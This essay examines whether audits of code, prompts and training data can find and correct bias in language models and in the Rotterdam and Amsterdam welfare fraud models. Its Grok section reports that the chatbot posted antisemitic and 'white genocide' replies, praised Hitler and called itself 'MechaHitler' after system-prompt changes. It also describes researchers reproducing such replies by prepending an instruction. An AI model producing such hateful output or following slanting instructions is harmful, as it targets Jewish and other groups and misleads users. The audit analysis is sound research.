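# Auditing the code and training data of language models for bias

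## What a code and data audit examines, and what is claimed for it

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok use those probabilities to write their answers one piece at a time. Some of the answers are racist, sexist or politically one-sided, and people often respond by demanding an inspection of what went into the system. A code and data audit is one such inspection, covering the system's source code, written instructions and training data. A behavioural test instead measures the model's outputs on chosen inputs, for example by asking the same question twice with only the nationality changed.

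Whether a code and data audit can trace a biased answer to its origin and help correct it depends a good deal on which part of the chatbot the bias comes from, because some parts are much easier to read than others.

### How a chatbot's answer comes about

Development starts with a corpus, a collection of text that usually comes mostly from the web. Developers cut the corpus down with filters, which are word lists or classifiers that decide which documents enter training. A filter can be a very short rule. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, assembled a corpus of Polish print from 1800 to 1918 and published every threshold. One of them keeps a scanned document only if common function words make up at least 3% of it, a rough check that the text is Polish. Anyone can read that rule, but Kocur had to run the filter over the documents to learn that a threshold of 5% would have removed 373 files,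 including the richest available encyclopedia of what a nineteenth-century Pole knew.

Software then splits the remaining text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, the model learns to predict the next token throughout the corpus as a training program adjusts its weights. These weights are the billions of numbers that determine the model's output, and nobody can read them like program code. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant through further training on example answers and preference judgements.

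When a user types a question, application code builds the model's input. It puts a system prompt (written instructions from the operator) before the conversation, and in many products it adds web text that a search has just retrieved. The model computes probabilities for the next token from this input, and the application code picks a token and appends it. This repeats until the answer is complete.

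| Part | What an auditor can read | What reading alone leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Documents, with their sources, dates and proportions | Which documents matter for a given answer |
| Filters | Word lists, classifier code, thresholds, records of rejected text | What they remove, until someone runs them |
| Pretraining | Training code, settings, checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) | What the model will learn from this text |
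| Post-training | Example answers, preference judgements, instructions to raters | How far the lessons spread beyond the examples |
| Weights | The numbers | Nearly everything, until someone runs or probes the model |
| System prompt | The full text | How the model responds to it |
| Application code | The program and the history of its changes | Little, if the program is small |
| Retrieved text | Logs, if the operator kept them | What the next search will return |

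The distinction affects how a problem can be fixed. When Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages in 2025, the reported cause was in the code and instructions around the model, which a person can read and edit in an afternoon. Behavior that the weights have learned from trillions of tokens cannot be edited this way.

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably an auditor's best case at present. The Swiss universities and the supercomputing centre behind the model publish its weights, intermediate checkpoints, training code, data preparation code, a list of all training datasets with versions and licences, the preference data, a charter of the values they train towards, and the chatbot's system prompt. Other projects come close. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces checkpoints, data mixtures and code for every major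 training stage, expressly so that others can audit them. Even so, nobody can read a whole corpus of this size. The first Apertus models trained on 15 trillion tokens, which one person would need tens of thousands of years to read, even without stopping. Auditors therefore search the corpus, sample it or run a classifier over it, and with each of these methods they find only what they thought to look for.

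Most developers disclose far less. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. The 27 releases that offered weights but few other development materials met 5.2 criteria on average, and none gave access to its training code or documented the mix of subject domains in its corpus. The 14 that came with substantial code and data resources averaged 16.1. The label "open source" does not guarantee complete data either. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) explains that the Open Source Initiative's definition permits training data that the developer documents but cannot share. Its model relies on this for one licensed corpus, about 1.3% of the tokens in the first training phase. Some laws give regulators access to more than developers publish, but the general public could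 audit most models only at the level in the first row of the table.

### The same code, different text

The training code of a language model contains surprisingly little that could be biased. Its core is a formula, the next-token training loss:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of the training text, θ is the model's weights, and p_θ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and a probability near 0 adds a lot. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it, and goes on to the next batch of text. The formula has no terms for race, gender or politics, so they can enter only through x. It also doesn't depend on what the tokens represent, and Xu and colleagues apply it unchanged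 to images and sounds that software has converted into tokens.

Suppose that a corpus contains the words "the nurse said that" 1,000 times, followed 800 times by "she" and 200 times by "he". If the model gives "she" the probability q and "he" the probability 1 − q, these passages add −800 log q − 200 log(1 − q) to the loss. The sum is smallest where 800/q = 200/(1 − q), that is, at q = 0.8. With logarithms to base 2, the average loss per passage is then 0.72 bits, compared with 1 bit for a model that gives the two pronouns equal probability. Training therefore moves the model towards the four-to-one ratio in the text. If the same program were run on a corpus with 500 of each pronoun, it would move the model towards q = 0.5, and an auditor who compared the code used in the two cases would find no difference.

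Actual networks use the same weights for all contexts rather than storing a separate probability for each phrase. What a model learns about nurses therefore also depends on training text about doctors, mothers and hospitals, and the model assigns probabilities even to phrases that never appear in the corpus. The count of a common phrase in the corpus may be a fair guide to the probability the model gives it, but counting is much less clearly useful for predicting how the model will answer a question nobody has written down before.

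Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, come close to running the experiment at full scale. They trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, and a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation on present-day web text. As one would expect, the older-text model trails its twin on tests of knowledge, although removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halves the gap. The two do about equally well on basic language understanding. The older-text model also predicts later text less well. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a loss of 1.138 bits per byte on text from before the cutoff and 1.605 on text from after it. Bits per byte is the loss above with base-2 logarithms, divided by the length of the text.

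Levine and colleagues measured knowledge and skill. On prejudice, they only warn that the model reflects the culture and values of its training texts and can offend. The two models also differ in more than the date of their texts, because the old documents contain many scanning errors, which slow learning. Still, the pair is good evidence for the general point, and Kocur's Polish models add evidence about prejudice. Trained from scratch on print from 1800 to 1918, they produce antisemitic statements even though no line of their code instructs them to.

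A model reflects its training text, which can give a distorted picture of the society that wrote it. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) gives the example of Wikipedia, which covers men and women unequally, so a model trained on it will be more gender-biased than the world. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) lists further distortions in historical text, including which papers the archives happened to keep and how well a scanner could read them. An auditor who wants to anticipate a model's bias needs the actual corpus, after filtering, because general knowledge about the period or the web is a poor substitute.

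### Four kinds of bias

"Bias" covers several things that call for different evidence. The most obvious is overt hostility, meaning statements that insult, threaten or demean a group. Examples include the antisemitism of Kocur's models and some of the views on gender, ethnicity and rank that *Lüshi-1840* (2026) warns of in a model of classical Chinese. Searching the data looks most promising for this kind of bias, because hostility is comparatively easy to recognise in both answers and training documents.

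A stereotyped association is a tendency to link a group with a trait or an occupation, as in the example of the nurse, and it can exist without any single sentence being offensive. Researchers measure such associations by giving a model a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical version of a text and recording which it prefers. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) applies this method to reward models, which learn from human preference judgements and then score candidate answers during post-training. Of 16 such models, 12 significantly preferred the gender stereotype and none preferred its opposite, while on race seven preferred the stereotype and seven its opposite. One model had an average score close to zero only because a strong gender stereotype and a strong lean against religious stereotypes nearly cancelled out, so an average across all types of bias can mislead.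 The results also place stereotypes in the post-training stage, where a search of the pretraining corpus would not find them. For pretraining, *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) finds more male than female references across several corpora and a male-centred bias in the models trained on them. One would expect this match if the text caused the bias, but it does not prove that it did.

Unequal treatment of otherwise equal inputs shows up only when the responses are compared. In the classic studies, researchers send employers pairs of equivalent résumés, one from an "Emily" and one from a "Lakisha", and count the replies. With a language model, the changed detail may be a name, a nationality or a dialect. Each answer can look reasonable by itself, and it is hard to say what an auditor would look for in the training data, because the unequal treatment is a difference between two outputs rather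 than a property of any document.

Political slant is a consistent lean towards one side across many policy questions. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) shows how it can be defined for both training data and trained models, using the known leaning of the news outlets in the corpus and the stances expressed in texts and model outputs on eight issues, such as the expansion of the welfare state. Even the standard for judging slant is disputed, because people disagree about where the neutral point lies.

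### The claim and its three parts

The hope that people put in audits has a respectable precedent in airline booking. In the 1960s American Airlines launched SABRE, a computer system that travel agents came to use to book flights on many airlines. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) recount in *Auditing Algorithms* that staff noticed agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, and chose sorting criteria that put American's own flights there. After complaints and antitrust investigations, a US regulator in 1984 required every such system to disclose its criteria for ordering flights, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked. With this information, a competitor could see why a flight came first, predict where another would rank, and identify which weight should change.

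ITIF (2018), a technology-policy think tank, described source code disclosure as one of the two most popular ideas for regulating AI, but opposed the idea, arguing that regulators should hold companies accountable for outcomes. The R Street Institute's *When it comes to criminal justice AI, we need transparency and accountability* says the public should be able to scrutinise the code, the weights of the variables and the anonymised training data of algorithms that inform criminal sentences.

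The strongest form of the argument for these audits is that a model's behaviour comes entirely from its code, instructions, data and some random numbers, so anyone who has all of these has the complete cause of every biased answer. On this view, a competent auditor must be able to find what produced the bias, and the bias will disappear once the developer removes its cause.

The premise is more or less right. With the same ingredients and enough computing power, an auditor could in principle train the model again. But to possess the complete cause of something is a long way from knowing which part of it matters, and the conclusion runs together three claims that can come apart:

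- The causal claim: an audit can find what produced a biased output. The evidence should be that the output changes when someone alters the suspected item and leaves everything else alone. A hateful document in the corpus is a suspect and no more.
- The predictive claim: an audit can tell in advance how the model will behave. This requires a forecast made before anyone looks at the outputs, since almost any bias will seem to have an obvious source in a large enough corpus once one knows what to look for.
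- The corrective claim: an audit can guide a change that works. To establish this, someone has to make the change and test the model again, including on inputs that played no part in the original complaint.

An auditor might be able to trace a fault after it appears but not predict it, or predict a bias from the general make-up of a corpus but not identify any single document responsible. Faults are also harder to correct in a model than in a conventional program. When programmers at an airline edit a sorting rule, the next search uses the new rule, but deleting a document from a corpus leaves the model's weights unchanged until the developer retrains the model or trains it further.

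SABRE is a slightly imperfect precedent for code audits, because people found its bias in the search results rather than by reading the program. Travel agents and rival airlines noticed that the first result was often a longer and more expensive American Airlines flight, and the criteria were disclosed afterwards.

### Code audits among other methods

Sandvig and colleagues distinguish five ways to audit an online platform. In a code audit, researchers obtain the algorithm and read it. In the other four, they work from outside by surveying users about what they see, sending automated queries, creating false accounts that impersonate different kinds of people, or recruiting real people as testers. The paper judges recruited testers the most promising. It is sceptical of the code audit, partly because companies guard their algorithms and spammers would exploit them if they were disclosed. Its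 deeper objection is that no platform's code contains a line that checks whether a user is white and then discriminates. Many algorithms do nothing objectionable until they process particular data, so discrimination may result from the combination of algorithm and data. The discussion site Reddit had published part of its ranking code, and expert programmers disagreed in public about what it did. They made progress by feeding data into it and watching the results.

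*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) generalises the objection, arguing that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated process is fair. It argues that experts often cannot tell from the code what a program will do, and that even complete code cannot settle some simple questions, such as whether the right person won a computerised lottery, because the draw depends on the state of the machine at that moment. With machine learning the problem is worse, because the code shows the learning method but not the rule that the system derived from its data, as in the nurse example above. Flaws can also go unnoticed in readable code. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* cites Heartbleed, a security flaw that remained in public code on hundreds of thousands of web servers from 2011 to 2014, although everyone agreed on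 what the code ought to do.

Kroll and colleagues use cryptography to argue that a decision rule need not be disclosed to be checked. An agency can publish a sealed digital commitment to its rule before using it, and later prove that a given decision followed from that rule without revealing it. This proof establishes consistency, which they call "procedural regularity", and they acknowledge that a consistent rule can still be bad policy. The method helps rather little with chatbots, because an operator could prove that the same weights answered every user even if those weights treated speakers of one dialect worse than speakers of another.

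The other half is persuasive, but it is mainly an argument about source code. With the training data as well, an auditor can examine what the system derived its rule from, and Kroll and colleagues do not show that such an auditor must fail. A year later, in *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018), Kroll argued that algorithms are fundamentally understandable. The thesis is therefore a good reason to reject the demand for code alone, but only evidence from actual cases can settle whether the demand for both code and data is justified.

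*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by what the auditor can access. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities behind each token. White-box access covers the weights and everything the network computes with them, and lets the auditor train the model further. Outside-the-box access, the paper's own term, covers source code, documentation, training data and the developer's internal test results. A code and data audit in the sense used here falls almost entirely under outside-the-box access.

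The case against relying on outputs alone is strong. A chatbot has too many possible inputs to try them all, so tests can reveal bias but can't rule it out. A system may pass a statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the system's answers to pass it without fixing the underlying problem. Access to code and data helps auditors mostly by narrowing down where to look. For instance, if the people who supplied the preference judgements came from a narrow group, that suggests particular social biases to test for. Inspecting the data has also uncovered problems nobody had noticed, including hateful and child-abuse material in widely used training sets.

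Companies have an interest in this dispute. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote this statement and call it unsubstantiated, but they do not claim that reading code and data can replace testing. In their table of techniques, outside-the-box access lets an auditor evaluate data and use source code, but not run a test set, which requires querying the model. They call white-box and outside-the-box access "necessary but not sufficient". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) disagrees with them less than the two papers' titles suggest. It defends black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit, because such access yields concrete evidence about the particular system.

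The makers of talkie had all of these kinds of access to their own model. They wanted no text from after 1930 in the corpus, so they filtered the documents with a classifier they had written to detect anachronisms. An early version of the model could still name Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws, and the released version can give some details of the Second World War. The model's answers revealed the leak, but the makers needed control of the corpus and the filter to start repairing it. Bias is harder to filter out than text from the wrong period, because a document's date is either before 1931 or not, while a document that will lead a model to treat two groups differently may have no feature that a filter or a reader could recognise.

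## Welfare fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam: audits of small models with code and data in hand

The hope that audits can trace and correct bias probably comes partly from work on systems much smaller than a chatbot. Rotterdam and Amsterdam each built a model to decide which people on welfare, or applying for it, the city should investigate. Each model takes a row of facts about one person and returns a risk score between 0 and 1, so neither is a language model. Journalists obtained the code and the trained model in both cities, along with training records in Rotterdam and test results on real applicants in Amsterdam. Because the models are small and so much material is available, they should be among the easiest cases for using a code and data audit to find, predict and correct bias.

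### Getting hold of Rotterdam's model

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and each year it investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. Some had to show bank statements, and officials visited others at home, where they reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, and the magazine WIRED published their investigation of the model in March 2023, after two years of trying to get its code and data. According to Lighthouse Reports (2023), the reporters sent more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries, and no other city released as much as Rotterdam. Such access remains rare, and *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that few independent evaluations of deployed systems exist.

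Rotterdam first released the source code, a list of the variables with their relative importance, and its own performance evaluations. It released the trained model after further negotiation. The city refused to release the training data because of privacy concerns and sent charts of each variable's distribution instead. The reporters found the underlying records in the source code of the chart file, where the city had accidentally left them. The records lacked names, phone numbers, postcodes, and the labels recording whether investigators had found a violation.

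The model learned from 12,707 past investigations, according to WIRED coverage reprinted by PS News (2023). It uses 315 variables and consists of 500 decision trees. Each tree contains up to nine questions about a person's record, such as whether the person is female. The whole model therefore has at most 4,500 questions, which a patient person could read in full. The answers determine a value for each tree, and the program adds up these values and scales the sum into a score.

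### What the variables and records revealed

The variable list alone was enough to raise serious suspicions of bias. About 20 variables concern language, and others record caseworkers' opinions of a person, including comments on physical appearance. Language can be a proxy for ethnicity, meaning it can stand in for a characteristic the model should not use. In 2021 the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, warned in *gekleurde technologie* that low literacy might act as a proxy and bias the results. Nearly two years later, the journalists published tests that bore out the warning, so auditors can correctly predict bias by examining a model's variables.

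The training records had problems that a list of variables would not reveal. Only 52 people in them, or 0.4%, were under 27, whereas a representative set of that size would have had about 880. Age was by far the most important variable in the city's evaluations, and young people tended to score highest, yet the model had learned about them from very few examples. About half of the training cases involved a violation, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. Some cases came from anonymous tips or from campaigns aimed at a particular group, such as young men in one neighbourhood, and a model trained on them may learn investigators' habits as well as any real differences in fraud.

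The code included a script that checks whether people of a given gender, age, district or relationship status are over-represented among the highest scores. Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used the script.

The names of a model's variables do not show how much each one matters. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) reports how an expert panel judged which of Rotterdam's variables a city may fairly use. The panel rejected gender, postcode, low literacy, number of children and caseworkers' views of a person's assertiveness, among others, but accepted age, the variable with the most influence on the scores. The city's importance ranking showed how heavily the model relied on age, but such a ranking does not show whether being older raises or lowers the score.

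### Running the model on altered records

The reporters ran the model to measure the direction and size of any bias. They first compared the scores of real groups, such as the men and women in the training records. Then they made two copies of all the records, changed only the gender field so that everyone was male in one copy and female in the other, and scored both. Any difference in scores between the copies must therefore come from that field. Like the city, they treated the top tenth of scores as high-risk.

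| Characteristic | Comparing real groups | Changing only this characteristic |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher than men's | Almost 0.02 higher |
| Being a parent | About 1.7 times the expected share of high-risk scores | 1.09 times, with one child |
| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to be high-risk | More than 1.5 times as likely, compared with having passed 720 days ago |

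Most of the gap between parents and non-parents came from variables correlated with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. But other variables partly hid the effect of gender. When the reporters changed only gender, women were about 1.25 times as likely as men to get a high-risk score.

Changing all the Dutch proficiency variables from strong to poor made a high-risk score about 2.2 times as likely. Yet Turkish speakers were under-represented in the high-risk group, which someone reading only the variable list would probably not have guessed. Being single made little difference, but the length of a person's current or last relationship mattered. When the reporters changed several characteristics together, they found that a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be rated high-risk as a single Dutch man.

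This is good causal evidence of which inputs raise a score in the version of the model that Rotterdam used in 2020 and 2021, but it does not explain why the model learned to raise the score for being a woman. The reporters did not have the labels, so they could not check whether women in the records had committed more violations, or whether the model's mistakes affected women more.

Rotterdam's own tests had also found bias, which the city never managed to eliminate. It told the reporters that it changed the selection of variables four times before it suspended the model in 2021.

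### Amsterdam's fairer model

Amsterdam tried to keep bias out of its model, Smart Check, from the start. The model considered only 15 characteristics of an application, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), copied from MIT Technology Review, reports that the city deliberately left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. A council of welfare recipients and advocates had objected to year of birth in particular, according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform.

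Amsterdam trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. It chose an explainable boosting machine, which calculates a separate contribution from each characteristic and from some pairs of characteristics, then adds them up. An auditor can therefore plot how the score rises or falls with an applicant's assets. The city flagged an application for investigation if its score exceeded 0.56.

When Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documentation in early 2023, the city provided them immediately. Privacy law prevented it from sharing the applicants' records, so city staff ran the reporters' tests and returned totals by group. The reporters therefore had to place some trust in the city's results. The city could not exactly reproduce a few of its own earlier results, although the differences were small.

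In a first trial, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

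Nobody could have found this bias by reading the 15 characteristics, since none of them mentions nationality or gender. Suppose that having more past addresses raises the score and that migrants have had more addresses. An auditor could see how addresses contribute to the score, but the gap between migrants and others depends on how many addresses each group has had, so calculating it requires records that include nationality.

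Even the direction of the bias depended on the measure, as the city's figures for the original model demonstrate:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were mistaken | 39.6% | 33.3% |

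A flag was more likely to be a mistake if the applicant was Dutch. When the share of applications that warrant investigation differs between groups, a model generally cannot equalise this and other error rates all at once. Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

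### Reweighting the training data

The city's correction was reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training without altering the case itself. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula for the weight of a case from group s with outcome c:

w(s, c) = P(s) · P(c) / P(s, c)

P(s) is the share of all cases that belong to the group, P(c) is the share with the outcome, and P(s, c) is the share with both. The numerator is the share that would have both if group and outcome were unrelated.

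In an invented example of 1,000 past cases, 300 concern people with a non-Western nationality and 700 concern people with a Western nationality. Investigation was warranted in 200 of the non-Western cases and 300 of the Western ones. That is half of all cases, so if there were no link to nationality, we would expect 150 warranted cases in the non-Western group. Each of the actual 200 therefore gets a weight of 150/200 = 0.75, and each of the group's 100 harmless cases gets a weight of 1.5. In the Western group, the weights are about 1.17 for warranted cases and 0.88 for harmless ones. In the weighted data, exactly half of each group warrants investigation. Amsterdam moved its weights in the same directions.

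Reweighting removes the gap in the data by design. In a worked example for *AI Fairness 360* (2018), a software toolkit for measuring and reducing bias, men's and women's rates of high income start about 20 percentage points apart, and reweighting brings the gap close to zero before any model is trained on the data. An inspection of the reweighted data would therefore find nothing wrong, even if the retrained model were biased.

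After retraining, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants in the city's tests. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened, which the city did not notice because its bias analysis left out whether applicants had children. The groups also differed more in the share of flags that were mistaken.

In 3,000 simulated datasets, Ionescu and colleagues found a different drawback: reweighting can equalize error rates between groups by making the model worse for one of them. Their motivating examples are medical, so the harm lies in missing a case. Reweighting narrowed the gap in missed cases between two groups, but when the group with the higher rate of true cases was a minority, about three-quarters of the improvement came from missing more cases in that group. Overall accuracy barely changed, so checking accuracy alone would not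 have revealed the problem.

### The live pilot

Before the pilot, the city described Smart Check in the *Researchworthiness* entry of the Algorithm Register, a government website. In what amounts to a forecast, it stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better than staff at selecting applications to investigate.

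The city then ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model in mid-2023. This time the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, so both original biases had reversed. It also led to more investigations than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate.

The threshold of 0.56 was probably too low, which would explain the surplus of investigations. More than half of the training cases warranted investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Reweighting shifts errors away from non-Western applicants, but one would expect it to make the groups more equal, not to reverse the bias. Neither the city nor the journalists established the cause, even with the code,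 a readable model and only 15 inputs.

Chance may explain part of the gap between women and men. If the pilot had included 800 women and 800 men, and the model had wrongly flagged 15% of the women and 12.3% of the men, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in nine. If both percentages were twice as high, it would arise roughly one time in 65. The city's research platform describes the bias analysis as inconclusive, which may be fair for a sample of this size. It also reports that false positives fell, which conflicts with Lighthouse Reports' account. Lighthouse's account seems more reliable here because it draws on error counts for each group.

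In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. Some of the project's staff had wanted to test for about another year. Applications went back to the caseworkers, who also wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often, according to the city's own measurements.

### What a language model lacks

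The Rotterdam test worked because gender was a named field that the reporters could change while keeping nearly everything else the same. They had to respect more than 130 dependencies between variables, such as a parent having at least one child, but they could find these in the code and data. A language model has no such field. A user's nationality may be stated in the question, or the model may infer it from a name, a dialect or a mention of a home town. A tester can swap the word for the nationality and compare the answers, but there is no complete list of the ways a conversation can indicate someone's group, and the result for one question may not hold for another.

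The welfare datasets also differ from a language model's training data. Each record holds an earlier answer to the question the city wanted the model to answer, with the relevant facts in columns. This is why the reporters could count the people under 27 and Amsterdam could calculate a weight for each combination of nationality and outcome. A web page about gardening belongs to no group and has no outcome, so the reweighting formula cannot be applied to it. Developers could use a classifier to label web pages, but they would first have to decide which of a chatbot's many possible behaviours the labels should concern. The size of a pretraining corpus adds to the difficulty.

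Small models also take little compute to retrain. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and Amsterdam could change its weights and check the result. Repeating the pretraining of a large language model for every suspected cause of bias would take far too much compute, although researchers have retrained language models on altered text on a smaller scale.

Comparing a model's outputs on altered copies of an input is the part of these audits that is easiest to apply to language models. It requires only the ability to run the model, not access to its source code or training data.

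## Grok's antisemitic posts in 2025: a cause reported in code and instructions

A bias that comes from a chatbot's system prompt or application code should be far easier to trace and remove than one in the model's weights. Grok is a good test of this because xAI blamed two sets of racist or antisemitic replies in 2025 on instructions added to the model's input without permission or by mistake.

Users of the social network X prompt Grok by tagging it in a thread, and Grok replies publicly in the same thread. The model's input therefore includes other users' posts as well as xAI's instructions.

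### The "white genocide" replies of May

In mid-May 2025, Grok's replies about baseball, animals and taxes began to mention an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes a user who asked whether a pitcher's reported pay was accurate and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. xAI announced that someone had changed the prompt on 14 May without authorisation. According to the company's statement, quoted by IT-Online, the change directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic".

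Outsiders could partly test this explanation without seeing the text of the change. The website Informed Comment (2025) reports that independent researchers added an instruction before the question, telling the model to treat the claims of white genocide as true and to cite the chant "Kill the Boer", and got similar replies. An instruction of this kind is therefore enough to produce the behaviour, although the test cannot establish what xAI's prompt contained. The replies also suggest an instruction because a prejudice learned from training text would not easily explain why the model changed the subject from baseball.

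A smaller case had occurred in February, when users asked Grok to show its reasoning and found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed a colleague, and the company withdrew the instruction.

After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and invited the public to comment on every change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the person responsible had bypassed the company's review process. xAI therefore also promised stricter checks on edits and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. By the summer, outsiders could read more of Grok's instructions than most companies disclose for their chatbots.

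### Sixteen hours in July

On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over the same weekend the company edited Grok's published prompt. Fortune (2025) compares the new version with one from two months earlier, in which xAI had instructed Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authorities or media. In the new version, xAI instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that had good evidence. The Verge, a technology news site, reported these edits on 7 July.

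At about 11 pm Pacific time that day, xAI separately changed code upstream of the bot. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of the company's later explanation. According to xAI, the update accidentally restored "deprecated" instructions, which programmers have retired but not deleted, and these affected how Grok interpreted users' posts.

The worst posts came the next day. An apparent troll using the name Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok commented on the surname with "every damn time", a phrase that antisemites use about Jewish names. When a user asked which twentieth-century figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Adolf Hitler and recommended rounding people up and putting them in camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character, and wrote descriptions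 of raping a civil rights researcher. According to *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), a letter to Musk published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that Tuesday and froze the bot's account on X in the evening, although KEYT notes that people could still use Grok in a private tab. The company later gave 16 hours as the time the faulty update was live. Counting from 11 pm, that ends at 3 pm Pacific time, or 6 pm on the east coast, which is roughly when Grok's account first called the posts an error in Czopek's chronology. The dates in xAI's account are at least consistent with what the public could see.

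xAI's explanation changed during the week. In its first statement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), the company announced a ban on hate speech before Grok posts and mentioned updating the model "where training could be improved". On 9 July Musk called Grok "too compliant to user prompts", and he later blamed a "system prompt regression", according to PC Gamer. Late on 11 July xAI apologised and blamed everything on the upstream code, which it described as independent of the underlying language model.

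xAI says it ran ablations to find the lines responsible, removing parts of the instructions and observing what changed. It named three lines: a description of Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"; an instruction to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response; and an instruction to reply "just like a human" and keep the conversation engaging. xAI says these lines made Grok put engagement above its core values and reinforce any hate speech already in the thread. The company removed the old code and restructured the surrounding system.

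### Who found the fault, and who could check

This case is about as well suited to code review as a case can be. The reported fault was in plain English, xAI could date it to the hour, and removing it required no retraining. Even so, nobody found it by reading the code before the posts showed that something was wrong. xAI's own staff could read everything, but they still needed experiments to identify which instructions were responsible.

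Outsiders could verify very little of xAI's explanation. In his blog post *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, software developer Simon Willison points out that the line about offending people does not appear in the history of prompts xAI had published. The company updated that history by hand, and Willison urged it to automate the process. People who had studied the published prompts would have found a suspicious line, but it was not one of the three that xAI blamed. However, the headline of the Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to 'tell like it is.'*, dated 11 July 2025, echoes the unpublished wording, so someone outside the company may have learned of it shortly before xAI's late-night statement or at about the same time.

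xAI's description of the ablations included no figures, such as how often Grok produced hateful replies with and without each line. Its explanation also quotes an instruction to "follow the tone and context" of the user, which differs slightly from the line it had just listed. This may only be a loose paraphrase, but outsiders had no original to compare it with.

A careful reviewer might not have predicted the posts from the three lines. The instruction to reflect a post's tone should have caused some concern on a network with plenty of extremist posts. But none of the lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and a request for frank, human-sounding replies looks fairly harmless. The May incident was easier to predict. A reviewer who saw an instruction to affirm white genocide would have known what the replies would be about, though not that they would appear under questions about baseball.

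### The old instructions, the published line and the training

xAI's account fits the timing well. The most extreme posts followed the upstream update by hours, and there were no reports at the time of similar behaviour in the private version of Grok. If both versions used the same weights, which xAI did not confirm in detail, the difference must have come from the code and text around them.

Within a day xAI had withdrawn the "politically incorrect" line, introduced its ban on hate speech and suspended text replies, so the end of the posts can't be credited to removing the old instructions alone. Mirroring also explains some replies better than others. Gizmodo reports that the "Steinberg" comment answered the question "who is this lady?", and The Decoder mentions antisemitic replies that appeared without any clear prompting. Grok may have picked up its tone from other posts in the thread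 or from hidden text that screenshots do not show, but this is hard to know without the complete inputs.

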